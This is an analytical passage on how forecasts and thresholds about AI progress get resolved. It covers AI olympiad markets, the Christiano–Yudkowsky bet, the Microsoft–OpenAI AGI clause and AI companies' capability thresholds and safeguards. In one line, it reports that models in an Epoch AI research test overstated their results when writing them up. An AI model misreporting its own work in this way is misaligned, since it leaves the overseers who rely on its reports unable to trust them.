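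Under Polymarket's rules, the question would resolve to yes if "any AI gets a gold medal" at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) by the end of 2025, but two named sources had to demonstrate it, and both required more than a high score. The IMO Grand Challenge, a contest that researchers had proposed for AI systems, required developers to release their program's code before the first day of the olympiad. The AIMO Prize, a $10 million fund from the trading firm XTX Markets, requires winners to share their models publicly, and OpenAI and DeepMind had kept theirs private.

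Polymarket's traders followed the sources. In the last trades listed by Struct, a site that tracks the market, a share that would pay $1 if the answer was yes sold for a tenth of a cent.

| Question | What it required | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Manifold, several olympiads | Gold by the end of 2025 | Yes |
| Manifold, public models | Gold by a model that outsiders could run | No |
| Polymarket, 2025 | Gold shown by the Grand Challenge or AIMO | Final trades put yes at 0.1% |
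| Metaculus, open-source models | Gold by an open-source AI | Still open after the 2025 contest |

The last row is *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021), from Metaculus, a site where people forecast without betting. Its 296 forecasters later put the most likely date around August 15, 2026. Someone who gave 70% to both the first and third questions would have scored 0.09 on one and, if Polymarket closed as its price implied, 0.49 on the other.

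The requirement to release the code before the contest was meant to stop developers from adjusting the program after seeing the problems. But it also made the answer depend on business strategy as well as ability, since a company with the best mathematical AI might not want to give it away.

The difference in rules also makes prices hard to compare. Kalshi's *AI wins IMO gold medal this year?* named the Grand Challenge's committee and XTX Markets as its verifiers. In the months before the contest, a yes there cost about 30 cents on the dollar. Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad*, which allowed secret models, stood at 69%. Part of the gap probably came from the different rules rather than from different estimates of what AI could do.

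Polymarket used the same sources again in 2026. In June, Struct showed "yes" at 82 cents. After several models reached perfect scores in July, an unofficial copy of Polymarket's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026?* showed a chance of only 15% to 22%. People had bet only about $10,000, so a few traders could move the price. Still, a reader who knew only the price would have concluded that AI had done badly.

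A looser rule can make a forecasting question resolve earlier, as happened with the informatics olympiad. Metaculus resolved *When will an AI win a Gold Medal in the International Olympiad* (qumeric, 2022) to February 3, 2025, about six months before AI companies entered the 2025 contest in Bolivia. Shortly before that February date, OpenAI had reported that its o3 model reached gold level on the 2024 problems, and the rules apparently accepted an attempt made after the contest had ended.

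### The bet between Christiano and Yudkowsky

In November 2021, the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky were arguing about how suddenly AI would become powerful. They wanted a near-term event they disagreed about, and chose the mathematics olympiad. Christiano, who had attended the 2008 olympiad, first thought an AI gold medal was well over five years away. He became less sure within days, after looking up old problems and medal cutoffs.

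Christiano's final estimate was an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold by 2025, and a 4% chance that one would solve the hardest problem. Yudkowsky put the chance of gold at 16% or more.

Yudkowsky and Christiano bet credibility, measured in bits, instead of money. A forecaster gains log<sub>2</sub>(*p*/*q*) bits over a rival, where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome and *q* is the probability the rival gave it. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain log<sub>2</sub>(0.16/0.08), or 1 bit. If none did, Christiano would gain only log<sub>2</sub>(0.92/0.84), or about 0.13 bits, because both men expected that outcome. Christiano would need about eight such wins to cancel one by Yudkowsky.

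One bit means that a reader who had trusted both men equally should now give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano. Christiano first suggested that readers make this update, then added that they could reasonably change their views very little, since neither man had studied the question carefully.

Yudkowsky immediately objected to the Grand Challenge's requirement for open-source code. According to Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, he called it a "foolish little real-world obstacle" that could make a forecast false even if the ability existed. He therefore restated his forecast to be about "the technical capability existing by end of 2025". If he had accepted the original rule, the 2025 results would have counted as a no, and Christiano would have gained 0.13 bits instead of losing 1.

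The new wording created a smaller problem, because Yudkowsky's version could include an AI built months after the contest, while Christiano was forecasting one built before it. Christiano wrote that he would have given about 10% to a version that allowed attempts at the 2025 problems until the end of the year. With that forecast, a yes would have earned Yudkowsky 0.68 bits.

Manifold's question on the bet would resolve as yes if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. The question therefore didn't need detailed rules, but traders had to guess what the two men would say. Manifold closed a second version, for its sweepstakes, because the criteria were "not really good enough".

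Christiano gave more detailed rules before the contest. An AI could write its proofs in ordinary or formal language. It had to pick one answer per problem, work within 4.5 hours each day, and earn gold from complete solutions alone. Its developers could not adjust it after seeing the problems, nor could they make a hundred full attempts and report the best. Christiano also expected to accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible.

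According to the companies, both 2025 models met these conditions, since five complete solutions were worth exactly the 35 points needed for gold. The probability on Manifold was 45% at one point before the contest and jumped to 93% after OpenAI's announcement.

Neither model solved the sixth problem, which was the hardest under the rule Christiano had written in advance. Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, therefore called the bet's result "not super clear cut". Yudkowsky clearly won on the gold medal itself, but he had stated only a minimum probability of 16%. If that was his forecast, he scored 0.71 and Christiano scored 0.85, both of which are poor. Christiano's 4% forecast for the hardest problem scored an excellent 0.0016, and Yudkowsky had given no number to compare with it.

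### What the gold medal stood for

Christiano had said in advance that an AI gold medal might raise his estimate of the chance of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. By transformative AI, he meant AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. He would update less if the AI won without solving the hardest problems, because a gold medal can come from an easy year and his more confident belief was that machines would struggle with the problems that need original ideas.

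Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) shows that this distinction mattered. It uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. The five problems the models solved were rated 5, 15, 15, 20 and 25. The sixth was rated 50, a level only two other olympiad problems had reached since 2000. Only one other year since 2000 had at least five problems rated 25 or lower.

AI had already solved harder problems. AlphaProof solved one rated 40 in 2024, and in May 2025 Google announced that Deep Think had solved one rated 30 from the American national olympiad. The 2025 contest had no problems rated between 25 and 50, so its results could not show whether the new models had surpassed those systems. Epoch AI did see real progress in reliability, because each model wrote five long proofs without a gap, although it had only one submission per problem and no computer could automatically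 check proofs in ordinary language.

That last point deserves more weight than the article's title suggests. The 2025 results also came from general language models, whereas DeepMind's results the year before came from specialized programs. A forecaster who had expected only specialized programs to win gold would have learned a lot.

Before the contest, Greg Burnham, who analyzes AI and mathematics at Epoch AI, wrote *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?* (2025), in which he separated results that would generate hype from those that would be informative. He gave AlphaProof a 70% chance of gold, almost all of it from a year with few hard problems, according to an excerpt in *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* (2025). The contest was as easy as he had imagined, but language models won gold instead, and he said he had not expected them to write such proofs so soon. Taken literally,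 his AlphaProof forecast scores poorly. It was still more useful than a 70% forecast for "an AI wins gold", because it explained how an AI could win gold without a new ability.

The perfect scores of July 2026 required solving the hardest problem. AI thus showed the ability that Christiano had thought most unlikely by 2025 one contest after his deadline. His 4% forecast remains correct, but anyone who took it as a sign that AI would be unable to solve such problems for long was wrong.

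### Conditions that go out of date

Some questions stay open because their conditions no longer suit the systems they describe. In 2020, Metaculus asked when the first "weakly general" AI would appear. A single system had to:

- pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver Loebner Prize;
- score at least 90% on a difficult version of the Winograd schemas, which ask what a pronoun refers to;
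- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, a college entrance exam, from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
- explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

It also had to be one integrated system that could, for example, explain its answers.

These were sensible targets in 2020, when AI programs usually did one thing. Since then, the Loebner Prize has ended. Large language models are trained on so much of the internet that they have almost certainly seen more than ten SAT exams, and developers rarely publish the contents of their training data. Few companies have a reason to spend time on a 1984 video game. A model could therefore have every ability the question was meant to capture without anyone running the tests or being able to show that it met the limit on training data.

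The Turing test condition is also flawed because a judge can identify a commercial chatbot by asking how to make a chemical weapon. The chatbot will refuse in a recognizable way because of its company's safety rules, however intelligent it is.

In 2024, the median forecast for this Metaculus question was 2027. Critics doubted that forecasters were applying the written conditions. Some may have been predicting when AI would meet those conditions, others when it would meet their own idea of general AI, and others how leniently Metaculus would judge. The median combines these forecasts, so a move from 2030 to 2027 could mean that forecasters expect faster progress or just more lenient judging.

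Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and author, and Mitch Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus, wrote stricter rules for their 2002 bet. Kapor bet Kurzweil $10,000 that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. The loser's money goes to a charity the winner chose.

Three judges each interview one computer and three people by typed message, spending two hours with each, 24 hours in total. The computer has to convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank all four by how human they seem, and the computer's median rank has to equal or beat that of at least two of the people. A three-member committee oversees the test, with one member from each side and a third whom both accept.

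GPT-4.5's success in five-minute chats with students and online participants does not meet these terms. In two hours, a judge has far more chances to notice a contradiction or teach the other side something new. The rules have held up better than Metaculus's because they compare the machine with people and do not depend on a particular exam or game. But if nobody organizes the test before the end of 2029, Kapor's prediction that no machine will have passed remains literally true, however good the machines are.

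### Grading a whole record

A single odd ruling should matter less in a long forecasting record, but the result still depends on who grades it. In 1999, Kurzweil published many predictions for 2009 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He graded 147 of them himself in 2010 and found 115 entirely correct. He counted another 12 as "essentially correct" because he expected them to come true within a year or two, which brought his total to 86%.

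Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, asked volunteers to grade Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 independently, and published the results in 2013. The volunteers judged roughly half to be true or mostly true. When Armstrong repeated this with the predictions for 2019, volunteers rated more than half as plainly false.

The gap between Kurzweil's 86% and the volunteers' figure of about half could have arisen without dishonesty. A prediction that people will "commonly" use some device has no cutoff, and an inventor who knows of many early products may sincerely think it has come true. Volunteers may also be unaware of technology that exists. But Kurzweil resolved the doubtful cases himself, and each lenient reading raised his score.

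Leaving out doubtful cases can distort a record even more. Suppose a forecaster gives 80% to each of ten events. Six clearly happen, and the other four are disputed. On the six clear cases alone, the forecaster's average Brier score is 0.04, which is excellent. If the other four count as no, the average is 0.28, which is worse than saying 50% every time. An honest summary would give both figures, or at least the number of cases left out.

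The date of a forecast matters too. Mowshowitz quotes a list of median forecasts for the first AI gold medal at the mathematics olympiad:

| Date of forecast | Median year for AI gold |
|---|---|
| July 2021 | 2043 |
| July 2022 | 2029 |
| July 2023 | 2028 |
| July 2024 | 2026 |

The 2021 forecast was 18 years too late, and the 2024 forecast was off by one year. Someone who wanted to praise the forecasters could cite the last row, while a critic could cite the first. In 2021, Alexander Wei, who later announced OpenAI's result, predicted that by July 2025 AI would solve 30% of MATH, a set of contest problems far easier than the olympiad. He thought everyone else was too optimistic.

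#### Surveys of AI researchers

Katja Grace and colleagues have repeatedly asked AI researchers when machines will reach various milestones. In their 2016 survey, 352 researchers estimated dates for 32 tasks. The full wording of a task was often much stricter than its short name.

The Go milestone required an AI to defeat the best players after training on only as many games as those players had played. AlphaGo had already beaten Lee Sedol, but its win did not count because it had played far more games than any person could. The median researcher expected the milestone to take about another 18 years. The StarCraft milestone required an AI to beat the best players at least half the time while watching a video of the screen. In 2019, AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of players, but this did not meet the required win rate against the best players, and it received data about the units instead of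 video.

Nobody is assigned to judge whether AI has met the milestones in the surveys, so whoever later writes about them decides. Writers who go by the milestones' short names will conclude that AI met them early and that the experts were too cautious. The experts' record looks better when writers use the full text, because fewer milestones then count as met.

Wording also changes the forecasts. In the 2023 survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question asked about every occupation instead, the date was 2116. A machine that can do every task in a job can presumably do the job, so the 69-year gap reflects how people respond to wording more than it reflects anything about AI, and no later verdict can show both forecasts to be good.

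#### Hinton and the radiologists

In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists and that it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. He allowed that it might take ten years, a period that ended last month.

If the forecast was about the whole job, it failed, because radiologists still read scans, talk to other doctors and perform procedures, and hospitals have hired more of them. If it was about spotting suspicious screening mammograms, AI had roughly matched radiologists by 2023. The forecast was that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, so it missed on both performance and timing. On a mixed set of difficult scans in 2025, the best general-purpose model still did much worse than board-certified radiologists.

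Hinton told *The New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly in 2016. He said he had meant only image analysis, and thought he had been wrong about the timing but right about the direction. That reading is plausible, but his advice about training made sense only if the forecast covered most of the job. A student who followed it would have given up a career that was still in demand ten years later. A fair record would mark the five-year forecast as wrong and count the progress on mammograms as partial support for a narrower forecast that he did not make.

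### Was an AI a superhuman forecaster?

In September 2024, the Center for AI Safety announced a forecasting bot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o and described it as superhuman. On 177 events from Metaculus, the bot was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 87.0% for the crowd of human forecasters.

A difference of 0.7 percentage points on 177 events is about one event. The measure also counted a forecast as right if it was on the correct side of 50%, so forecasts of 51% and 99% counted the same. If the event happens, a 51% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.24 and a 99% forecast gets 0.0001, where lower is better.

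The more serious objection was that the bot may have seen the answers. The events were already over when the researchers ran the test, so the bot had to search for news as if it were still in the past. Critics at the forecasting company FutureSearch argued that searches limited by date can still return pages updated since, which may reveal what happened. This is a form of contamination that comes from search results instead of training data.

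Danny Halawi, who had worked on an earlier forecasting system, ran the bot's code on 324 other questions. The crowd did clearly better, scoring 0.141 to the bot's 0.195 (lower is better). The claim did not hold for forecasting in general, although the bot had produced respectable forecasts in seconds.

The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench avoids leaked answers by asking about events that have not happened yet. In October 2025, superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, had a difficulty-adjusted score of 0.081, while the best language model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101 (lower is better). The institute projected that models would catch up around November 2026, with a plausible range from December 2025 to January 2028. Much stronger models have appeared since October 2025, so these scores don't show how today's models compare with superforecasters.

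The 0.02 gap equals the change from reversing one ruling on a 70% forecast in a 20-question record. ForecastBench uses many more questions, and many of them come from data such as prices and temperatures, which leave little room for argument. In a contest with a few dozen questions about AI milestones, the resolver's rulings could easily make the wrong forecaster win.

### Better rules and what they cost

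Forecasters can agree on a judge in advance. *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* describes a private bet that used Metaculus's terms without the open-source condition and made Mowshowitz the judge if the two sides disagreed. A judge can deal with events that nobody foresaw, but others then have to trust that person, and traders who don't know the judge may end up forecasting how he or she tends to decide.

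Longer rules leave less for the judge to decide. The Manifold question that stood at 69% set time limits, banned internet access, and required a reliable report within a month of the contest. Traders still noticed that the rules would let a developer adjust its program after seeing the problems, without training on them. The creator replied that stricter checks would probably have excluded the kind of announcement the question was meant to count. Astral Codex Ten notes that prediction markets already put great effort into their rules and still can't foresee every case. It also discusses a proposal to have language models write pages of unlikely cases, but points out that a model might make one up.

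Relying on a single source to settle a question reduces argument but gives that source great power over the result. Polymarket once asked whether Russia would capture a Ukrainian town and named a research institute's maps as the authority. Hours before the deadline, someone at the institute marked the town as captured, and the market paid out on yes. The change then disappeared from the map, and the institute said it had not approved it.

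A resolver can also cancel an unclear question. This is fair to the bettors, who get their money back, but if resolvers cancel mostly difficult cases, the remaining record overrepresents the easy ones. For a disputed olympiad score, Christiano suggested instead resolving the bet at his own probability that official graders would have awarded gold. If he had settled on 60%, a 70% forecast would have scored 0.6 × 0.09 + 0.4 × 0.49 = 0.25. This keeps the case in the record, but people can still dispute whether the probability should be 60% or 80%.

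Asking several narrow questions instead of one broad one is probably the most useful change for claims about AI. Forecasters could predict separately whether any AI scores enough for gold, whether outsiders can run it, and whether it solves the hardest problem. In 2025, the answers would have been yes, no and no, with no need for a dispute. But separate questions mean more work for forecasters and fewer bets on each question, which makes the prices less reliable. Someone also has to think of the right distinctions beforehand, as Yudkowsky did with the open-source rule and Christiano with the sixth problem.

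## Contracts and safety rules that depend on a finding of human-level AI

Christiano and Yudkowsky risked only their credibility on the olympiad, but Microsoft and OpenAI had billions of dollars at stake on a vaguer question. The terms of their contract would change once OpenAI had built AGI. AI companies have also promised to add safeguards when their models can do the work of certain experts. The people who decide whether AI has reached these levels often gain or lose by the answer.

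### The AGI clause

When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to cover its costs, with Microsoft as its preferred partner. The deal excluded AGI, and OpenAI later stated on its website that its nonprofit board would determine when the company had reached it. The exclusion gave the board a way to withhold OpenAI's most powerful technology from Microsoft.

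OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition doesn't specify which humans, or whether "most" refers to occupations, hours or wages. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, Willison (2026) points out that a contract that depends on the arrival of AGI needs a more concrete definition.

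OpenAI had the power to declare AGI and would have benefited from doing so early, because it could then have kept its new systems to itself or sold them through Microsoft's competitors. Microsoft would have lost its rights to the technology it had paid to develop, so it had good reason to want a late declaration.

In December 2024, the news site The Information reported that a 2023 agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI set a financial test for AGI. OpenAI would reach it only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This test protected Microsoft, and accountants could check it more easily than the charter's definition, but it did not measure ability. A program that does only one thing well might earn $100 billion. If competitors kept prices low, an AI that outperformed every office worker might earn much less.

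The companies changed the process again in October 2025. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify it, according to OpenAI (2025). By then, less depended on the verdict:

| Term of the October 2025 agreement | Effect of AGI |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products | None, since they ran through 2032 either way |
| Microsoft's exclusivity, including sole sale of access to the models through its Azure cloud service | Ended |
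| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods | Ended, if 2030 had not come first |
| OpenAI's payments of a share of its revenue to Microsoft | Ended |
| Limits on the computing power Microsoft could use to build AGI with OpenAI's technology | Ended |

The revenue share was 20%, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*. If OpenAI's revenue had been $40 billion a year, a one-year delay in the panel's verification of AGI would have been worth $8 billion to Microsoft. An early verdict would have ended the limits on Microsoft's own AGI research, but that gain would have been much smaller than the lost revenue.

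The panel took the final decision away from OpenAI, but its members would still have had to interpret the term "AGI". The contract defined it, but the October announcement does not give the definition. Qualified experts disagree about AGI even when they look at the same results, as the *Nature* comment and the replies to it showed a few months later. The choice of panel members could therefore have decided the verdict before they looked at any evidence.

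In April 2026, the companies removed the clause. *Next Phase of Microsoft Partnership*, published by OpenAI, states that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft will continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a fixed total. Microsoft keeps its license through 2032 but no longer has exclusive rights. OpenAI gave up the chance to stop paying early in return for the cap and the freedom to sell through other cloud companies. Microsoft no longer has to worry that a declaration will cut off its income.

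Five months later, OpenAI cited GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score when it declared the start of an AGI era. Under the 2025 terms, OpenAI could have submitted that claim to the panel, and Microsoft would have had a strong reason to argue that the score came from a favorable test setup. Under the new terms, the claim did not affect what either company owed the other.

Microsoft and OpenAI first tied money to an undefined term, then tried replacing it with a sum of money and a panel of judges, and finally settled on dates. Dates work much better for dividing revenue because nobody can dispute them. But they don't serve the clause's original purpose, because Microsoft's license now covers anything OpenAI builds before 2032, no matter how powerful it is.

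### Safety thresholds that refer to human skill

A capability threshold is a stated level of AI ability that obliges a company or government to act once an AI system reaches it. Many thresholds in AI companies' safety policies describe that level by comparison with people. The table paraphrases some from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025.

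| Company | AI research | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation | AI could replace one of the few hundred leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need to make a new weapon |
| OpenAI | AI helps as much as giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant | AI gives people with basic training meaningful help in making a known weapon |
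| Google DeepMind | AI could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost, or has substantially sped up AI progress | AI helps people with low to medium resources enough to add to the severe harm expected |

OpenAI and Anthropic each have a further threshold for biology. OpenAI's higher one covers helping experts make a dangerous new weapon. Anthropic's lower one covers helping someone with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make a known weapon.

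In the AI research column, the comparison groups are mostly the companies' own employees, which makes sense because the companies want to know whether AI could take over their research. But outsiders cannot test Google's research teams or Anthropic's engineers, so they have no human baseline to compare with a model's score. They may see only whether the company judged that the model reached a threshold. For example, the model card for Google's Gemini 4 Argon lists both of the company's AI research thresholds as not reached, according to FutureSearch.

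### The virology test

Outsiders have built a biology test with an expert baseline. *Virology Capabilities Test*, published by Götting, Medeiros and colleagues in April 2025, presents 322 questions about practical problems in virus laboratories, such as why an experiment has failed. Many include a picture. The researchers gave 36 virologists questions matched to their specialties and let them search the internet. The virologists averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and beat 94% of them on the questions in their own specialties.

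These experts are a stronger comparison group than most because they answered questions in their own field and could look things up, unlike the physicians in Microsoft's first diagnosis study. Their low average still needs explaining, because if specialists usually disagree with the official answers, some of those answers may be wrong.

The scoring probably explains much of the difference between the model's score and the experts'. Each question lists several statements, and the test taker gets credit only for judging all of them correctly. Suppose each question has five statements and a virologist judges each statement correctly 75% of the time. The virologist would get credit for 0.75<sup>5</sup>, or 24%, of the questions. A model that was right about each statement 85% of the time would get 44%. A gap of about ten percentage points per statement could therefore produce the reported scores,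 although "twice the experts' score" sounds like a much larger gap.

o3 did outperform most virologists on these questions, as claimed, but the companies' thresholds depend on whether a person could make a weapon with the AI's help. That person would also need materials, equipment and manual skill, and would have to ask the AI the right questions. Members of the public did this badly in Bean's medical trial.

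### Anthropic's safeguards of May 2025

Anthropic faced this kind of evidence when it prepared to release Claude Opus 4. In its policy at the time, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Since October 2024, the policy had also required Anthropic to add the safeguards if it could not make an affirmative case that a model was far enough below each threshold.

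A model would cross this threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In one test, Anthropic gave people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. According to the system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's abilities and risks, people with only the internet scored an average of 25%, and those who also had the model scored 63%, about 2.5 times as much. Anthropic had judged that a factor of 5 would mean significant additional risk and that the risk would be acceptable at a factor of 2.8 or less.

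The result was therefore just within the acceptable range, but the groups were small and each average had a margin of 13 points. Combining the extremes gives a factor from about 1.3 (50/38) to 6.3 (76/12), a crude range that includes both of Anthropic's limits. On May 22, 2025, Anthropic announced that it had not determined whether the model had crossed the threshold, but could no longer rule it out as it had for earlier models. It adopted the stricter safeguards, which it calls ASL-3.

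These safeguards include programs that scan requests and answers for dangerous content, extra checks on users who need exemptions, payments to outsiders who find ways around the filters, and tighter security to prevent theft of the model. Eight days earlier, Anthropic had narrowed the security requirement so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as an employee with the skills to steal the model. Anthropic's reason was that the main danger came from large numbers of users with access to an unguarded model, and few employees could steal one. This is plausible, but the company loosened the requirement just before having to meet it.

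By September 2026, Anthropic had judged that its newest model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon (*System Card*, 2026). This does not show that Claude Opus 4 could do so 16 months earlier. Nobody has settled that question, and Anthropic's decision did not require an answer to it.

### When to act on uncertain evidence

A simple calculation shows when it makes sense to act before the evidence is settled. Let *p* be the probability that a model has crossed a threshold, *M* the cost of missing it, and *F* the cost of a false alarm, meaning safeguards that turn out to be unnecessary. Waiting has an expected cost of *pM*, and acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*. Acting is cheaper when *pM* > (1 − *p*)*F*, which rearranges to

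*p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*).

If missing a crossed threshold causes nine times as much loss as a false alarm, the company should act when the probability that the threshold has been crossed exceeds 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. At a probability of 30%, the expected loss is 2.7 times the loss from a false alarm if the company waits, and 0.7 times if it acts.

Safety policies and laws usually state a standard of proof instead of a probability. One company might add safeguards only when it is at least 95% sure that its model has crossed the threshold, while another might add them unless it is at least 95% sure that its model hasn't.

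| Probability of crossing | Company that requires proof | Company that requires ruling out | Calculation with *M* = 9*F* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | Waits | Waits | Wait |
| 8% | Waits | Acts | Wait |
| 30% | Waits | Acts | Act |
| 97% | Acts | Acts | Act |

When the probability that a threshold has been crossed is between 5% and 95%, as it is for most disputed findings, the two companies respond to the same evidence in opposite ways. Further argument about the test results will not change this unless it moves the probability outside that range. Requiring a 95% probability makes sense only if a false alarm is 19 times as bad as a missed threshold, and few people would say that about biological weapons.

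The calculation assumes that safeguards work perfectly. If they prevent only a share *s* of the harm, the company should act when *p* exceeds *F*/(*F* + *sM*). If they prevent half the harm and *M* is still nine times *F*, the cutoff rises from 10% to 18%.

A bigger difficulty is that nobody knows *M* for a catastrophe that has never happened, and the company estimates all the numbers itself. The company also bears most of the harm from a false alarm, through delays and annoyed customers. The public would bear most of the harm from a missed threshold, so a company that considered only its own losses would wait too long to declare that a threshold had been reached.

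Anthropic's September 2026 decision on its higher biology threshold was the opposite of its May 2025 decision. The company judged, "with some uncertainty", that its newest model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons. It released the general version of the model with the same biological safeguards as the previous model. The two decisions could be consistent if the probability that the new model had crossed the threshold was very low, or if stricter safeguards would have been much more burdensome. Readers can't tell whether they were consistent, because "some uncertainty" could mean 3% or 30%.

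### Whether a model could replace a junior researcher

In October 2024, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could significantly advance AI development. In March 2025, it split this threshold into two levels. A model would reach the lower level if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. At first, Anthropic could use automated tests of programming and research tasks to show that its models fell short. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored so well on most of these tests that Anthropic could no longer use them to show this.

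Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of its staff. None of the 16 participants thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools built around it. On that basis, Anthropic decided the model had not crossed the threshold.

The staff knew the job and used the model every day, so they could notice weaknesses that a test would miss. But the sample of 16 was small, and by the formula for Pieces' error rate, up to 17% of similar employees could have disagreed. People can also misjudge how much AI helps them, as METR's first trial with programmers showed, and these employees worked for the company that wanted to release the model. METR's outside review of Anthropic's February risk report (METR, 2026) found that the staff survey provided little evidence about risk because of its size, its coarse questions and the way they were framed. An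 updated version, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, concluded that the report did not adequately support its finding of very low risk.

Anthropic acknowledged at the time that ruling out the threshold had become increasingly difficult and required judgments that were "more subjective than we would like". It had already promised to publish a report on the risk of sabotage for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. In May 2025, the company had also taken a precaution without first settling whether a model had crossed a threshold.

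Two weeks later, Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. The current thresholds refer to the pace of progress or to the entire research staff, which is a much higher standard, rather than to entry-level researchers.

### Epoch AI's test of research ability

Surveys would matter less if someone could test research ability directly. Epoch AI tried this in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent an AI training method as good as one that human researchers had recently developed, which the models had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results when they wrote them up.

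Two newer models did better, though neither fully solved the task. Both had already been exposed to the human method, so their results do not show whether they could have invented it. This kind of contamination is hard to avoid in research tests, because a discovery is no longer a fair test once models have been exposed to it.

The comparison group was also unusually strong, because Epoch AI chose a method that had worked, and many human researchers who look for a better training method never find one. The test shows that these models fell well short of a successful human team, but it doesn't show whether they fell short of a typical researcher.

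AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a different kind of test, in which agents worked on two research questions that human researchers had answered but not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but those researchers rejected both results. Both studies found the models much better at running experiments than at producing research an expert would accept.

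### Twice the pace of progress

Anthropic's threshold has a second part because AI might greatly speed up research without being able to replace a researcher. This part is met if the company observes or expects AI abilities to improve at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and at twice the fastest rate it has sustained without that help. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate further.

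Anthropic defines doubling the pace of progress as making two years' progress in one. If computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold, and a year at double the pace brings an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), not an 18-fold one. Doubling researchers' productivity might not meet this definition, because twice as much work may not produce twice as much progress.

In July 2026, Anthropic narrowed the threshold. The revised wording excludes, for example, a case in which AI makes research twice as fast as it would otherwise be, but the overall pace stays the same because ideas are becoming harder to find. Anthropic explained that the threshold is meant to catch self-reinforcing AI progress, and that a steady pace might continue without accelerating.

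In its risk report the next month, Anthropic stated that AI was speeding up progress by less than a factor of 2. But the private version gave a central estimate of just under 2 and described exceeding 2 as "plausible", according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR read the private version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking they had not.

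METR also made its own estimate in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the figures behind this, which come from an index that combines many benchmark scores:

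| Measurement | Current rate compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main estimate | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, and stressed how uncertain this was. The range is too wide to tell from the data alone whether the true figure is above or below 2. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far too small to measure, but it could determine whether a company has met its threshold.

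On November 10, 2026, Anthropic stated in an amendment to the prospectus for its sale of shares that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found no separate announcement on the company's website. The company wrote that it had decided "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current ones. The system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, states that the model had not met the threshold, although the assessment was uncertain.

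The two documents are consistent, since one is about a single model and the other about where the company's research is heading. Acting on a forecast has a clear advantage, because by the time benchmark scores show faster progress, the research that caused it is already finished. But a forecast is even harder for outsiders to check than a measurement, and Anthropic did not disclose which future models it meant or how much acceleration it expected.

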